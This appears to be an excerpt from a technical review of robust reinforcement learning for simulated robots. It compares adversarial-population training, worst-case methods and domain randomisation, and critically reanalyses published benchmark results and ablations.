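On the Hopper, training with three adversaries and domain randomisation give almost the same mean return, 1,598 and 1,636. Domain randomisation scores between 1,560 and 1,710 on every variation, while training with three adversaries scores about 2,200 on five variations and about 600 on the other three. On those three, ordinary PPO scores about 560 and training with one adversary about 500, so it is doubtful that adversarial training helped there.

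The three failures seem to have a common cause. According to their descriptions, variations C, E and G raise the foot's friction, and A, B, D, F and H lower it. The failures are in the rows labelled C, E and H, but the results list H before G, so those two labels may have been swapped. If they were, the policies do badly in exactly the variations that raise the foot's friction.

This would make sense, because an adversary that can only alter motor commands has no good way to imitate a foot that sticks to the floor, so the policy never trains for it. Domain randomisation scaled the friction of every part by a factor of up to 1.3, so its policy did train with higher friction. More adversaries of the same kind would not help, because they would all have the same limits. The comparison also shows that averaging doesn't always produce a weak minimum. Domain randomisation trains on an average too,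 but its average included the conditions that mattered in these tests.

The Ant's eight variations fall into an easier half and a harder half:

| Mean return on the Ant | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four easier variations | 5,255 | 5,555 | 5,770 | 5,683 | 6,140 |
| four harder variations | 563 | 850 | 773 | 725 | 1,090 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the score by 215 points on the easier half of the variations and lowered it by 78 on the harder half. The small improvement in the overall mean therefore came entirely from variations where the robot was already doing well. On the hardest variation, the robot scored 420 ± 300 after training against one adversary and 210 ± 220 after training against three.

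That 210-point difference is uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the ten seeds, its standard error is about 118, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40 points in favour of three adversaries to 460 in favour of one. On the Half-Cheetah's hardest variation, the scores are 5,110 ± 730 for one adversary and 4,960 ± 1,280 for three, a gap of only a third of its standard error. On the Hopper's variation C, where training against one adversary did worst, training against three scores 120 points higher, with a standard error of about 92.

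The data don't establish a difference between one adversary and three on the hardest variation for any robot. The Hopper's larger gains on other variations are much clearer. On variation A, for example, the policy trained against three adversaries scores 1,040 points higher, nearly four times the standard error.

### When domain randomisation failed

On the Half-Cheetah, domain randomisation did worse than ordinary PPO even on the validation grid, which covers the range of masses and frictions used in training. Its policies did much better at low friction than at high. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that training for average performance had let the policy neglect part of the range.

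The means suggest a different explanation. Ordinary PPO averaged 5,659 on that grid and domain randomisation only 3,864, so the ordinary policy scores far higher even on the average-case objective. Training with domain randomisation must therefore have stopped at a policy well short of the best achievable average.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust of the methods they compared. They concluded that optimisation difficulties partly explained why it had been less robust with the original range. The adversarial methods avoided this problem because they don't require a friction range.

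### Fresh attackers against both methods

Curi and colleagues tested both RARL and RAP against newly trained attackers on six simulated robots. The adversaries applied forces to the robot's body, with each component limited to ±10. Each attacker trained with SAC for 200 episodes, and they repeated the whole procedure five times.

RAP and RARL both did badly under attack. On the Inverted Pendulum, RAP learned to keep the pole upright while its training adversaries disturbed it, but failed once the new attacker learned to exploit it. RAP's training population clearly did not include the strongest adversary. The paper shows the returns only in a bar chart, without numerical values, and doesn't report how many adversaries RAP used, so it gives little basis for deciding whether RAP or RARL was better protected.

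RARL and RAP also had little time to learn. They trained for 1,000 episodes, in 250 batches of four. The RAP policies of Vinitsky and colleagues trained for at least 70,000 episodes, since a run had 70 million steps and no episode lasted more than 1,000 steps. With four episodes per batch, each adversary in a population of three or more would get about one episode in each batch, or none. Curi and colleagues interpret the poor results as a sign that the two methods need a lot of data.

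The paper's own algorithm, RH-UCRL, trained for only 200 episodes and usually had the highest return under attack. It models the robot's motion with five neural networks. Where the networks disagree, there isn't yet enough data to predict the motion reliably. RH-UCRL chooses the policy using the most favourable predictions within that uncertainty and the adversary using the least favourable ones. Both therefore try actions whose effects are still unknown, and the new data make the model more accurate.

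To see whether the adversary's exploration matters, Curi and colleagues also trained a version called BestResponse, where the adversary relies on the average prediction instead. On the Inverted Pendulum, it failed under attack just as RAP did. In a separate test, the adversary could choose the pendulum's mass. BestResponse's adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the policy performed poorly with other masses. Using a population is meant to avoid this by starting several adversaries from different random parameters, whereas RH-UCRL directs one adversary towards disturbances whose effects are still uncertain.

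In *How to explore to find a robust control policy?* (2021), a post about the same work, Curi writes that every method's return was lower with the attacker, and that RH-UCRL's fell least. He also criticises the common practice of training with an adversary and then testing only with altered physics. Vinitsky and colleagues mostly tested RAP this way. Dong and colleagues later reran RAP and attacked the finished policies with newly trained adversaries. They believe that averaging over the whole population may reduce robustness.

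## Does training on the worst few adversaries protect better than averaging over all?

RAP draws its adversaries with equal probability, but Vinitsky and colleagues also mentioned training the policy only against a subset of the strongest ones. In 2023, Dong and colleagues tested a method of this kind, ROLAH (RObust reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Herds, where a "herd" is a population of adversaries). ROLAH did better against fresh attackers than RAP and RARL, which trains against a single adversary. Dong and colleagues took this as support for their view that "simply averaging over all the adversaries may decrease robustness."

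### One iteration of ROLAH

ROLAH starts with a policy and ten adversaries, all with random parameters. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the policy for a batch of episodes against each of the ten adversaries, and estimate its return against each.
2. Select the three adversaries with the lowest returns and update them, using the episodes just collected. Leave the other seven as they are.
3. Run new episodes against all ten adversaries and rank them again.
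4. Run the policy against the three that now rank worst, pool these episodes, and use them for a TRPO update of the policy.

(The published pseudocode has a minus sign in the policy's update, which would lower the return. This is evidently a misprint.)

Both updates follow from the worst-3 objective. If the policy's return against an adversary is not among the three lowest, a small change to that adversary does not change the mean of those three, so the gradient provides no update for it.

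The second ranking probably selects the same three adversaries as the first, because the update should make those three more harmful while the policy and the other seven adversaries stay the same. The selection changes only if an update makes a selected adversary less harmful or the estimates are noisy. Noise matters more in step 2, where an adversary can rank among the worst three just because the robot happened to fall in those episodes. That adversary then learns from the same unrepresentative episodes. The policy avoids this problem because step 4 collects new episodes.

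The policy may still get little practice against the strongest adversary. If that adversary topples the Hopper after 100 steps, and the Hopper lasts all 1,000 against the others, episodes with the strongest adversary make up 4.8% of training time steps under ROLAH and 1.1% under RAP.

The wind example shows when the worst-3 objective helps. Bracing against the wind earned 10 if the wind came from the expected side and 0 otherwise, while careful walking earned 6 in either wind. Suppose eight of the ten adversaries blow from the north and two from the south. Bracing north then has a mean of 8, so average-case training selects it over careful walking. Its worst-3 mean is 3.3, so ROLAH selects careful walking. If just one adversary blows from the south, the worst-3 mean of bracing north rises to 6.7, and ROLAH also selects bracing north, which still earns 0 in a south wind.

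### Results against fresh attackers

Dong and colleagues used the Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. The adversaries applied forces to chosen body parts, as in RARL, and RAP and ROLAH each had ten of them. After training, the researchers froze each policy and trained a new adversary to minimise its return, repeating this with ten random seeds. They ran the comparison with TRPO and again with PPO. The table gives the normalised returns under attack:

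| Task | Learning algorithm | RARL (one adversary) | RAP (mean of ten) | ROLAH (worst 3 of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TRPO | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.007 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| Half-Cheetah | TRPO | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Walker2d | TRPO | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.88 ± 0.009 | 0.68 ± 0.17 | 0.87 ± 0.24 |
| Half-Cheetah | PPO | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.39 | 0.51 ± 0.43 |
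| Walker2d | PPO | 0.51 ± 0.16 | 0.53 ± 0.24 | 0.71 ± 0.37 |

ROLAH scores higher than RAP in all six rows, by 0.23 on average. RAP and RARL score almost the same, averaging 0.46 and 0.45 over the six rows, so these results give no general reason to think that averaging over ten adversaries protects better or worse than training against one.

On the Hopper, whether RAP or RARL protects better depends on the learning algorithm. RAP scores 0.16 higher with TRPO, but RARL scores 0.20 higher with PPO. The TRPO results alone would suggest that averaging over a population strengthens protection, which the PPO results contradict. With PPO, RAP's score of 0.68 under attack is barely above the 0.65 of a policy trained without any adversary, and ROLAH's 0.87 is no better than RARL's 0.88.

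### How much of the lead needs an attacker?

The same experiments include tests with no disturbance and with random noise on the robot's actions. ROLAH often leads RAP in these tests too:

| Task | Learning algorithm | ROLAH's lead, no disturbance | Lead under random noise | Lead under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TRPO | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Half-Cheetah | TRPO | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
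| Walker2d | TRPO | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Half-Cheetah | PPO | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.18 |

If averaging left the policy with a weakness that only a strong adversary could exploit, the lead from training on the worst few adversaries should be small without a disturbance and large under attack. The two Half-Cheetah rows and the PPO row for Walker2d fit this pattern. On the Hopper with TRPO, however, most of the lead is already present without a disturbance.

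Walker2d with TRPO doesn't fit the pattern. RAP's policy scored only 0.43 without disturbance, while a policy trained with no adversary scored 0.85. The attack lowered RAP's score by 0.09 and ROLAH's by 0.16. RAP therefore scored low under attack mainly because its policy had never learned to walk well. We can learn little about the strongest adversary from this row, even though it shows ROLAH's largest lead under attack.

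In the noise test, RAP's PPO policy on the Hopper oddly scored lower under random noise (0.53) than under what the paper calls the worst adversary (0.68). This can happen because the noise acts through the motors and the trained attacker pushes on the foot, so the two belong to different allowed sets. But it could also mean that the attackers were weak. Dong and colleagues list one group of learning settings and describe no search over attackers' settings, which Andam and colleagues found to matter a lot for attacks on observations.

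### What the spreads can and cannot support

The ± ranges in the first table are wide and overlap in most rows, though overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations over ten independently trained policies, ROLAH's lead over RAP is between 1.2 and 3.4 standard errors in each row and averages about 4.5 standard errors over all six rows, which would be strong evidence that ROLAH does better. If the ± figures are already standard errors, the average lead is only 1.4 standard errors.

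The paper doesn't state whether its ± figures measure variation between separately trained policies or between repeated tests of the same policies, and some of the figures make the first reading doubtful. With TRPO on the Hopper, RAP's return is 0.84 ± 0 without a disturbance and 0.80 ± 0 under noise. Ten separately trained Hopper policies are unlikely to all reach the same return, and in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, RAP's Hopper returns had standard deviations of hundreds of points. The ± figures may therefore describe repeated tests of one or a few policies, in which case they don't show how another training run would turn out. RAP's failure on Walker2d could then be one unlucky run, on a task where only a small fraction of Pinto and colleagues' ordinary runs produced a stable walk.

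A third possibility is that the figures are means and standard deviations over ten attackers against the same policy. The mean is then the wrong summary, since only the most successful attacker counts. For ten normally distributed results, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, which gives these rough estimates of the minimum:

| Task | Learning algorithm | RARL | RAP | ROLAH |
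|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TRPO | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Half-Cheetah | TRPO | 0.11 | −0.31 | 0.20 |
| Walker2d | TRPO | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Half-Cheetah | PPO | 0.18 | −0.32 | −0.15 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

ROLAH would still be ahead of RAP in four rows, but RAP would win on the Hopper with TRPO, and the single adversary would come first on every task with PPO. These estimates depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution and shouldn't replace measured minima, but they show that the means alone don't determine the ranking.

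The scale of the returns is unclear too. ROLAH's PPO policy on the Hopper scored 0.97 ± 0.33 without a disturbance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, 1 cannot be the maximum return, because a mean of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.18.

### What the ablation changed

Unlike RAP, ROLAH trains its policy on the worst three adversaries, and only the worst three adversaries learn. An ablation, which removes or alters one part of a method, can help separate the effects of these two differences. On the Hopper, Dong and colleagues tested ROLAH-all, a version in which all ten adversaries learn in every iteration.

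Both descriptions of ROLAH-all, in the main text and in the appendix, mention only this change to the adversaries' updates. Neither mentions any change to the policy's step. Read literally, then, the policy in ROLAH-all still trains on the worst three, and the three methods compare as follows (with TRPO):

| Method | Which adversaries learn | What the policy trains on | No disturbance | Random noise | Under attack |
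|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | all ten | mean of all ten | 0.84 ± 0 | 0.80 ± 0 | 0.70 ± 0.007 |
| ROLAH-all | all ten | worst 3 | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.22 |
| ROLAH | worst 3 | worst 3 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.006 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |

ROLAH-all replaces RAP's policy objective, the mean return over all adversaries, with the mean over the worst three. This change lowered the return under attack from 0.70 to 0.63 and barely affected the other two returns. If averaging over all adversaries in the policy's objective were what weakened RAP, the return under attack should have risen. ROLAH keeps the same policy objective as ROLAH-all but changes which adversaries learn, and its return under attack is 0.21 higher.

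So the gain seems to come from the adversaries' updates, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out some benefit from the policy's objective. If the ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs, the 95% confidence interval for the change from RAP to ROLAH-all runs from a loss of 0.23 to a gain of 0.09. The interval for the change from ROLAH-all to ROLAH is a gain of about 0.03 to 0.39.

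In ROLAH-all, the policy's training gives as much weight to the worst three adversaries as in ROLAH, but the policy does no better than RAP. This counts against Dong and colleagues' explanation that RAP is weak because its policy training gives too little weight to the worst case. They could reply that the two updates belong together, because the worst-3 objective itself implies that the other seven adversaries receive no update. That is a fair defence of ROLAH as a whole, but it doesn't support their explanation of RAP's weakness.

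Dong and colleagues call the ablation's result consistent with RAP's weaker performance, which might mean that they see ROLAH-all as a kind of RAP, with a policy that also trains on all ten adversaries. On that reading, the ablation changes both the policy's objective and the set of adversaries that learn, so it cannot separate their effects. On either reading, the direct evidence against averaging in the policy's objective is weak. The missing experiment would train the policy on the mean of all ten adversaries while only the worst three learn. If that policy matched ROLAH's 0.84, averaging would be harmless, at least on Hopper.

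In a further test, the researchers took the worst adversary from each version's trained population and ran all the policies against it. ROLAH-all's policy failed against the worst adversary from its own population. It had met this adversary in training, so the failure can't be explained by a disturbance that training never found. The policy either never learned a defence or learned one and then lost it.

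### Why it might help to update fewer adversaries

The wind example suggests one explanation, which the experiments don't test. Suppose five adversaries blow from the north and five from the south, and the policy starts to brace against the north wind. If all ten learn, the five in the north tend to switch to the south, and the policy keeps adapting to whatever the population currently does, as it would with a single adversary. It could well then fail against an adversary it had met earlier.

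When only the worst three adversaries learn, the five in the north stay where they are, because the three selected are already in the south. As soon as the policy shifts towards bracing south, the northern adversaries become the most harmful and return to the worst three. The unselected adversaries thus preserve disturbances that the policy still has to withstand, and the population keeps the mixture that makes careful walking the best choice.

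Selective updating also has a drawback, because an adversary that starts out weak may never be trained, even if training would have led it to the strongest disturbance. The three that are most harmful at the start become more harmful with each update, so they tend to stay selected. Suppose again that 30% of random starts lead to the strongest disturbance. The chance that at least one adversary finds it is then 97% if all ten learn, but 66% if the same three learn throughout. The same three are less likely to stay selected as the policy improves, because once it can withstand them, others take their place.

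Whether memory or neglect has the greater effect probably depends on the task, and ROLAH-all was tested only on the Hopper.

### Unequal conditions

ROLAH needs many more episodes than competing methods. If every batch is the same size, one iteration takes 23 batches: ten for the first ranking, ten for the second and three for the policy's update. An iteration of RARL with one update for each player takes two batches. ROLAH's second ranking may use smaller batches. Dong and colleagues report 500 iterations for every method but not the total amount of simulation.

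ROLAH's policy update also benefits from pooling episodes from three adversaries. If RAP's policy learned from one batch, ROLAH's gradient estimate used three times as much data as RAP's and had about 42% less noise. This could account for some of ROLAH's lead, and it would also fit ROLAH's better returns without any disturbance. It wouldn't explain the difference between ROLAH and ROLAH-all in the ablation, because ROLAH-all's policy has the same advantage.

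Using ten adversaries may have put RAP at a disadvantage, since its performance in the original Hopper experiments generally declined with more than three. Vinitsky and colleagues also collected 100,000 time steps per training iteration, while Dong and colleagues list a batch size of 4,000. If the 4,000 are also time steps, and RAP split each batch among its ten adversaries, each adversary received about 400 steps per iteration, less than half of a full Hopper episode.

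The adversaries here also pushed on the robot's body, whereas in RAP's original experiments they added their actions to the robot's. Giving all three methods the same set of allowed adversaries makes the comparison with RARL and ROLAH fairer, but the result doesn't necessarily apply to the original version of RAP. Settings tuned for one kind of adversary may work poorly for the other, and Dong and colleagues don't describe tuning each method separately.

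### Only one value of k

The experiments test ROLAH only with k = 3. The most important missing case is k = 1, where the policy trains on only the worst of ten learning adversaries. RARL does not fill this gap because it has only one adversary in total. Without results for k = 1, it is unclear whether averaging over the worst three adversaries protects less well than using only the worst one, or whether it reduces excessive caution, as Dong and colleagues intended.

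Noisy return estimates are one reason to train on the worst k adversaries with k above 1. Suppose the policy's true return is the same against nine adversaries and lower against a tenth by one standard deviation of the estimation error. Choosing the adversary with the lowest estimated return picks the tenth 34% of the time, while choosing the lowest three includes it 65% of the time.

| Policy trains on | Iterations that include the strongest adversary | Its average share of the episodes |
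|---|---|---|
| worst 1 | 34% | 34% |
| worst 3 | 65% | 22% |
| all ten | 100% | 10% |

Training on only the worst adversary gives the strongest one the largest share of training on average, but leaves it out of two iterations in three. (For the last row, every iteration runs episodes against all ten.) The policy may forget its defence against the strongest adversary while that adversary is left out, so a larger k could protect better even though the average share is smaller. With more episodes per estimate, the error shrinks and this advantage of k = 3 disappears. The best k depends on how much simulation the designer can run, so testing one value of k with one batch size isn't enough to find it.

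### Later work

Hsu and Pajic, from the same research group, present a later form of the method, called ROSE, in their slides on robust control. They test it on five MuJoCo tasks, adding a third learning algorithm, DDPG, and another competitor, M2TD3, which is given advance information about which physical parameters may vary. They report that ROSE does better than M2TD3 in most tests with disturbances or attacks. They also say that a group of adversaries brings no obvious improvement when actions are discrete, meaning that the policy picks from a list of actions instead of setting a torque. The slides don't compare different values of k.

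Dong and colleagues' 2025 method searches for a worst-case distribution over adversaries. They also offer a simplified version that needs less computation and, they report, performs almost as well.

Independent tests are harder to find. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, put 17 robust learning algorithms into one software library and evaluated them under 273 combinations of disturbances. Their table of methods includes RARL and domain randomisation but neither RAP nor ROLAH. They found that the kind of disturbance a method was designed for doesn't reliably predict where it does well, so ROLAH's results against forces on the body may be weak evidence of how well it protects against other disturbances. In their RACER paper, Wu and colleagues review RARL's successors and discuss changes to the learning algorithm, the objective and the adversary's strength, but mention neither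 RAP nor ROLAH.

*Admissable* (2026) comes closer to testing average-case against worst-case training, though with a different kind of disturbance: sensor readings are removed from the policy's input, on the Hopper, Walker and Ant. "Uniform missingness" removes every reading equally often, which resembles average-case training, while in "adversarial missingness" an adversary chooses which readings to remove. The score is the return the policy can still achieve after losing its most important reading, averaged over five training runs. The paper recommends training with adversarial rather than uniform missingness.

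A tester can check every option open to this kind of adversary. The Hopper has 11 readings, so a tester can remove each in turn and be sure of finding the most harmful single removal, apart from estimation noise. No one can try every force a neural network might choose. Uniform training spends less effort on each reading when there are more of them. Each reading accounts for 9% of the removals on the Hopper, but for less than 1% on the Ant, which has 105 readings.

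## What do average-case and worst-case training achieve when the physics is uncertain?

Suppose the adversary can only choose the floor's friction and the masses of the robot's parts, and must keep them fixed for the whole episode. Each combination of values is then one fixed adversary. A tester can look for the worst combination by trying a grid of them, instead of training an attacker that might turn out to be weak. This makes uncertain physics the cleanest test of the average-case and worst-case objectives.

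In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) built 19 tasks of this kind from six MuJoCo robots. The number in each task's name is its number of uncertain parameters. In Hopper 1, friction can be anywhere from 0.1 to 3, and its normal value is 1. Hopper 2 adds torso mass, and Hopper 3 adds thigh mass. After training, the researchers tested each policy on a grid of ten evenly spaced values per parameter, which gives 10, 100 or 1,000 settings, and ran 30 episodes at each setting. The lowest average return at any setting estimates the policy's worst-case performance, and the mean over the grid estimates its average-case performance.

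A grid can overestimate worst-case performance by missing a bad region between its points, while noise pushes the estimate too low. For a policy that is equally good at all 1,000 settings, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes, the estimated worst case would be about 300 points too low. The method also works only for a few parameters, because ten values for each of ten parameters would make ten billion settings.

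### How each method chooses the physics

Domain randomisation here draws the physics settings uniformly. The policy doesn't receive them as input, so it has to use the same rule for all of them.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2017) also draws settings at random, but trains the policy only on the episodes with the lowest returns, for example the worst tenth. These episodes may not all come from the worst settings. Suppose a batch has ten episodes at a setting where the robot always falls, and 90 at settings where it falls one time in ten. The batch then has about 19 falls, ten of them at the dangerous setting. If every fall gives the same low return, only about half of the ten episodes that EPOpt keeps come from that setting. The benchmarks below don't include EPOpt.

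Tanabe and colleagues' own method, M2TD3, searches for the worst setting directly. It builds on TD3, a learning algorithm that stores past experience and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows an action. The program then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher predictions. In M2TD3, the critic also takes the physical parameters ω as input, and the training problem is

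$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\omega\in\Omega}\ \text{average over stored states of } Q\bigl(s,\pi_\theta(s),\omega\bigr),$$

where Q is the critic's prediction, π_θ(s) is the policy's action in state s, and Ω is the uncertainty set. Since the critic is a neural network, the program can calculate how a slightly higher friction would change the predicted return. It can therefore move ω towards worse values without running the simulator.

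This kind of search can get stuck at a setting that is only locally the worst, so M2TD3 keeps five candidates. At each update, it finds the candidate with the lowest predicted return, improves the policy against it, and adjusts that candidate slightly to lower the predicted return further. It replaces a candidate with a random new one if the candidate is too close to another or has been the worst in fewer than 5% of recent updates. This is the worst-k objective with k = 1, except that each adversary is a fixed physical setting. Dong and colleagues did not test k = 1.

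Tanabe and colleagues tested these design choices on InvertedPendulum 1, where the mass of the pole is uncertain. The worst-case return was 822 with five candidates, 577 with one and 907 with ten. Without the 5% rule, it was 541. The standard errors are between 89 and 145, so these differences are suggestive at best, except for the difference between one and ten candidates.

A softer variant, SoftM2TD3, trains the policy on all five candidates and weights each by the share of recent updates in which it was the worst. The objective therefore lies between the mean and the minimum over the candidates.

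### Worst case and average side by side

The table gives the worst-case return and then the mean return for the tasks with one uncertain parameter. Each figure is an average over ten training runs. "Ordinary" means TD3 trained only at the normal setting.

| Task | Range | Ordinary | Domain randomisation | SoftM2TD3 | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | torso mass 0.1–3 | 2,220 / 2,760 | 3,510 / 5,250 | 4,080 / 4,780 | 3,840 / 4,510 |
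| HalfCheetah 1 | friction 0.1–4 | −340 / 2,790 | 3,190 / 5,930 | 3,240 / 4,000 | 3,140 / 3,890 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | friction 0.1–3 | 30 / 3,730 | 6,760 / 8,110 | 5,070 / 6,040 | 5,270 / 6,000 |
| Hopper 1 | friction 0.1–3 | 400 / 2,390 | 528 / 2,570 | 598 / 2,670 | 621 / 2,680 |
| Small Hopper 1 | friction 0.1–2 | 2,840 / 2,970 | 3,420 / 3,440 | 2,230 / 2,440 | 2,880 / 2,960 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | torso mass 0.1–16 | 85,000 / 103,000 | 96,800 / 112,000 | 94,900 / 103,000 | 93,300 / 108,000 |
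| InvertedPendulum 1 | pole mass 1–31 | 24 / 734 | 318 / 932 | 653 / 917 | 822 / 966 |
| Walker 1 | friction 0.1–4 | 680 / 3,120 | 2,190 / 3,590 | 3,020 / 3,510 | 2,830 / 3,700 |

(The paper prints some scores in hundreds and others in thousands. Hopper 1's worst case appears as 6.21 and its mean as 2.68, although the mean is more than four times as high.)

If both methods fully optimised their objectives, domain randomisation would have the higher mean in every task and M2TD3 the higher worst case. This happens in only seven of the 19 tasks. M2TD3 is ahead on both measures in six others, and domain randomisation is ahead on both in the remaining six. Chance could explain some of these results, but others must come from training that stopped well short of the best policy for its objective.

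M2TD3 still does better in the worst case overall. It has the higher worst-case return in 13 tasks, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Domain randomisation leads by more than two standard errors only in Small HalfCheetah 1.

The soft variant of M2TD3 makes little difference. Its worst-case performance is higher than M2TD3's in nine tasks and lower in ten, and the counts are the same for mean performance.

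### One neglected pole mass

Averaging does worst on InvertedPendulum 1. The highest possible return is 1,000 and domain randomisation's mean is 932, so it falls short by 68 on average, or 680 in total over the ten pole masses on the grid. The shortfall at the worst mass is 682. Apart from rounding, the whole loss therefore comes from one mass in each run, and the policy balances the pole almost perfectly at the other nine. Tanabe and colleagues report that the failures occur when the pole is light.

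Here the shortfall against the worst of n adversaries is n times the average shortfall, the most the earlier inequality allows. M2TD3's mean return is only 34 points higher, but its worst-case return is higher by 504.

### How averaging can win on the worst case

In Small HalfCheetah 1, domain randomisation has a worst-case return of 6,760 and M2TD3 only 5,270, although M2TD3 trains for the worst case. A short calculation shows when this can happen. Let θ_A be the policy with the highest mean return A, let θ* be the one with the highest minimum M, and let s be the difference between θ_A's mean and its minimum. Then

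$$M(\theta_A)=A(\theta_A)-s\ \ge\ A(\theta^*)-s\ \ge\ M(\theta^*)-s.$$

Perfect average-case training therefore yields a worst-case performance at most s below the best achievable minimum. If imperfect worst-case training falls more than s short of that minimum, average-case training gives better worst-case performance. A narrow uncertainty set usually makes s small, because the robot behaves similarly at every setting.

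In Small HalfCheetah 1, s is 1,350 for the policies that domain randomisation found. Their results also show that a worst-case return of about 6,760 is achievable, so M2TD3 fell at least 1,490 points short of the best possible. In Small Hopper 1, M2TD3's worst-case return was 2,880, hardly better than the 2,840 from ordinary training, which never varied the friction.

Worst-case training is harder for several reasons. The critic has to be accurate for every setting as well as every state and action, and a search for its lowest prediction can end at a setting where that prediction is wrong. The worst setting also changes during training. On HalfCheetah 1, it switched between friction values of about 0.1, 0.5 and 4, so the policy's target kept changing, whereas with domain randomisation the target stays the same.

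The choice of learning algorithm can matter more than the choice of objective. When Tanabe and colleagues built their method, M2TD3, on DDPG instead of its successor TD3, the worst-case return on Ant 1 dropped from 3,840 to 1,280. Replacing M2TD3 with domain randomisation lowered it only to 3,510.

How the search proceeds matters too. The researchers adapted RARL so that its adversary sets the physical parameters instead of pushing the robot. On Ant 1 it scored −1,240 in the worst case, far below ordinary training, although it also had the handicap of using DDPG. They illustrate the problem with the function

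$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy,$$

where one player chooses x to raise f and the other chooses y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If the players take turns and each moves to the best reply, x becomes αy/2 and y then becomes −αx/2. With α = 3, each round multiplies y by −2.25, so the players move ever further from the solution. If both instead take small gradient steps at the same time, with a step size of 0.1, their distance from it shrinks by about 15% per step. M2TD3 updates the policy and ω simultaneously for this reason.

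Average-case training can also optimise badly. In Vinitsky and colleagues' Half-Cheetah experiment, domain randomisation neglected high friction. In HalfCheetah 1, where the friction range is much wider, it raised the mean from 2,790 under ordinary training to 5,930. If averaging over friction had caused the first failure, the same failure should have appeared here. This is further evidence that the failure came from poor optimisation rather than the average-case objective, although the two experiments also used different learning algorithms (PPO and TD3).

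### A second set of measurements

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, turned these tasks into a public benchmark and reran several methods on the versions with three uncertain parameters. RRLS stands for Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite. The table again gives the worst case and then the mean, averaged over ten seeds:

| Robot | Ordinary | RARL | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
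| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 960 / 4,651 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 |
| Half-Cheetah | −546 / 2,351 | −212 / 207 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 170 / 276 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 / 100,533 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 |
| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 360 / 2,493 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 |

The paper's tables show that domain randomisation beats RARL in the worst case on the Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker, although its text says the reverse, naming these three robots as the exceptions. Compared with ordinary training, domain randomisation raised both the worst case and the mean on all three robots, while RARL raised the worst case but lowered the mean.

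Domain randomisation also scores slightly higher than M2TD3 in the worst case on the Half-Cheetah, by 179 points with a standard error of about 317. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is naturally stable even when masses or friction change, so cautious training adds little. M2TD3 leads on the other four robots, but the lead is clear only on the Ant, where it is more than nine standard errors. The lead is 1.8 standard errors on the Walker and less than one on the Hopper and HumanoidStandup.

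Returns from different papers are hard to compare even when the task has the same name. The RRLS experiments used the published M2TD3 code and the same parameter ranges and five million training steps as Tanabe and colleagues, but M2TD3's worst-case return on the three-parameter Ant was 2,323, compared with 100 in the original paper. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in the simulated robot or its reward than from the number of test episodes. RRLS ran five per setting instead of 30, which would tend to lower the estimated worst case.

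### Adding one bad case at a time

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoid the unstable two-player search. Their method, IWOCS (Incremental Worst-Case Search), solves a series of ordinary training problems:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomisation.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the setting where the current policy does worst.
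3. Train a new policy for that setting alone, together with a critic that predicts its return.
4. Combine the policies. In each state, compare the critics' predictions and follow the policy whose critic predicts the lowest return.
5. Search for the worst setting of the combined policy, and stop if its return there is as high as predicted. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The idea depends on a condition from the theory of robust Markov decision processes: the best return that one policy can guarantee across all settings must equal the return that a policy trained for the hardest setting gets in that setting. This condition can fail if the uncertainty set is not rectangular, and physical parameters don't form a rectangular set. In Grand-Clément's two-action problem, a policy trained against either adversary always reaches the good state against that adversary, but no memoryless policy can reach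 it more than half the time against both.

To compare methods, Zouitine and colleagues rescale each return v so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and, if it improves on TD3, M2TD3 scores 1:

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|}.$$

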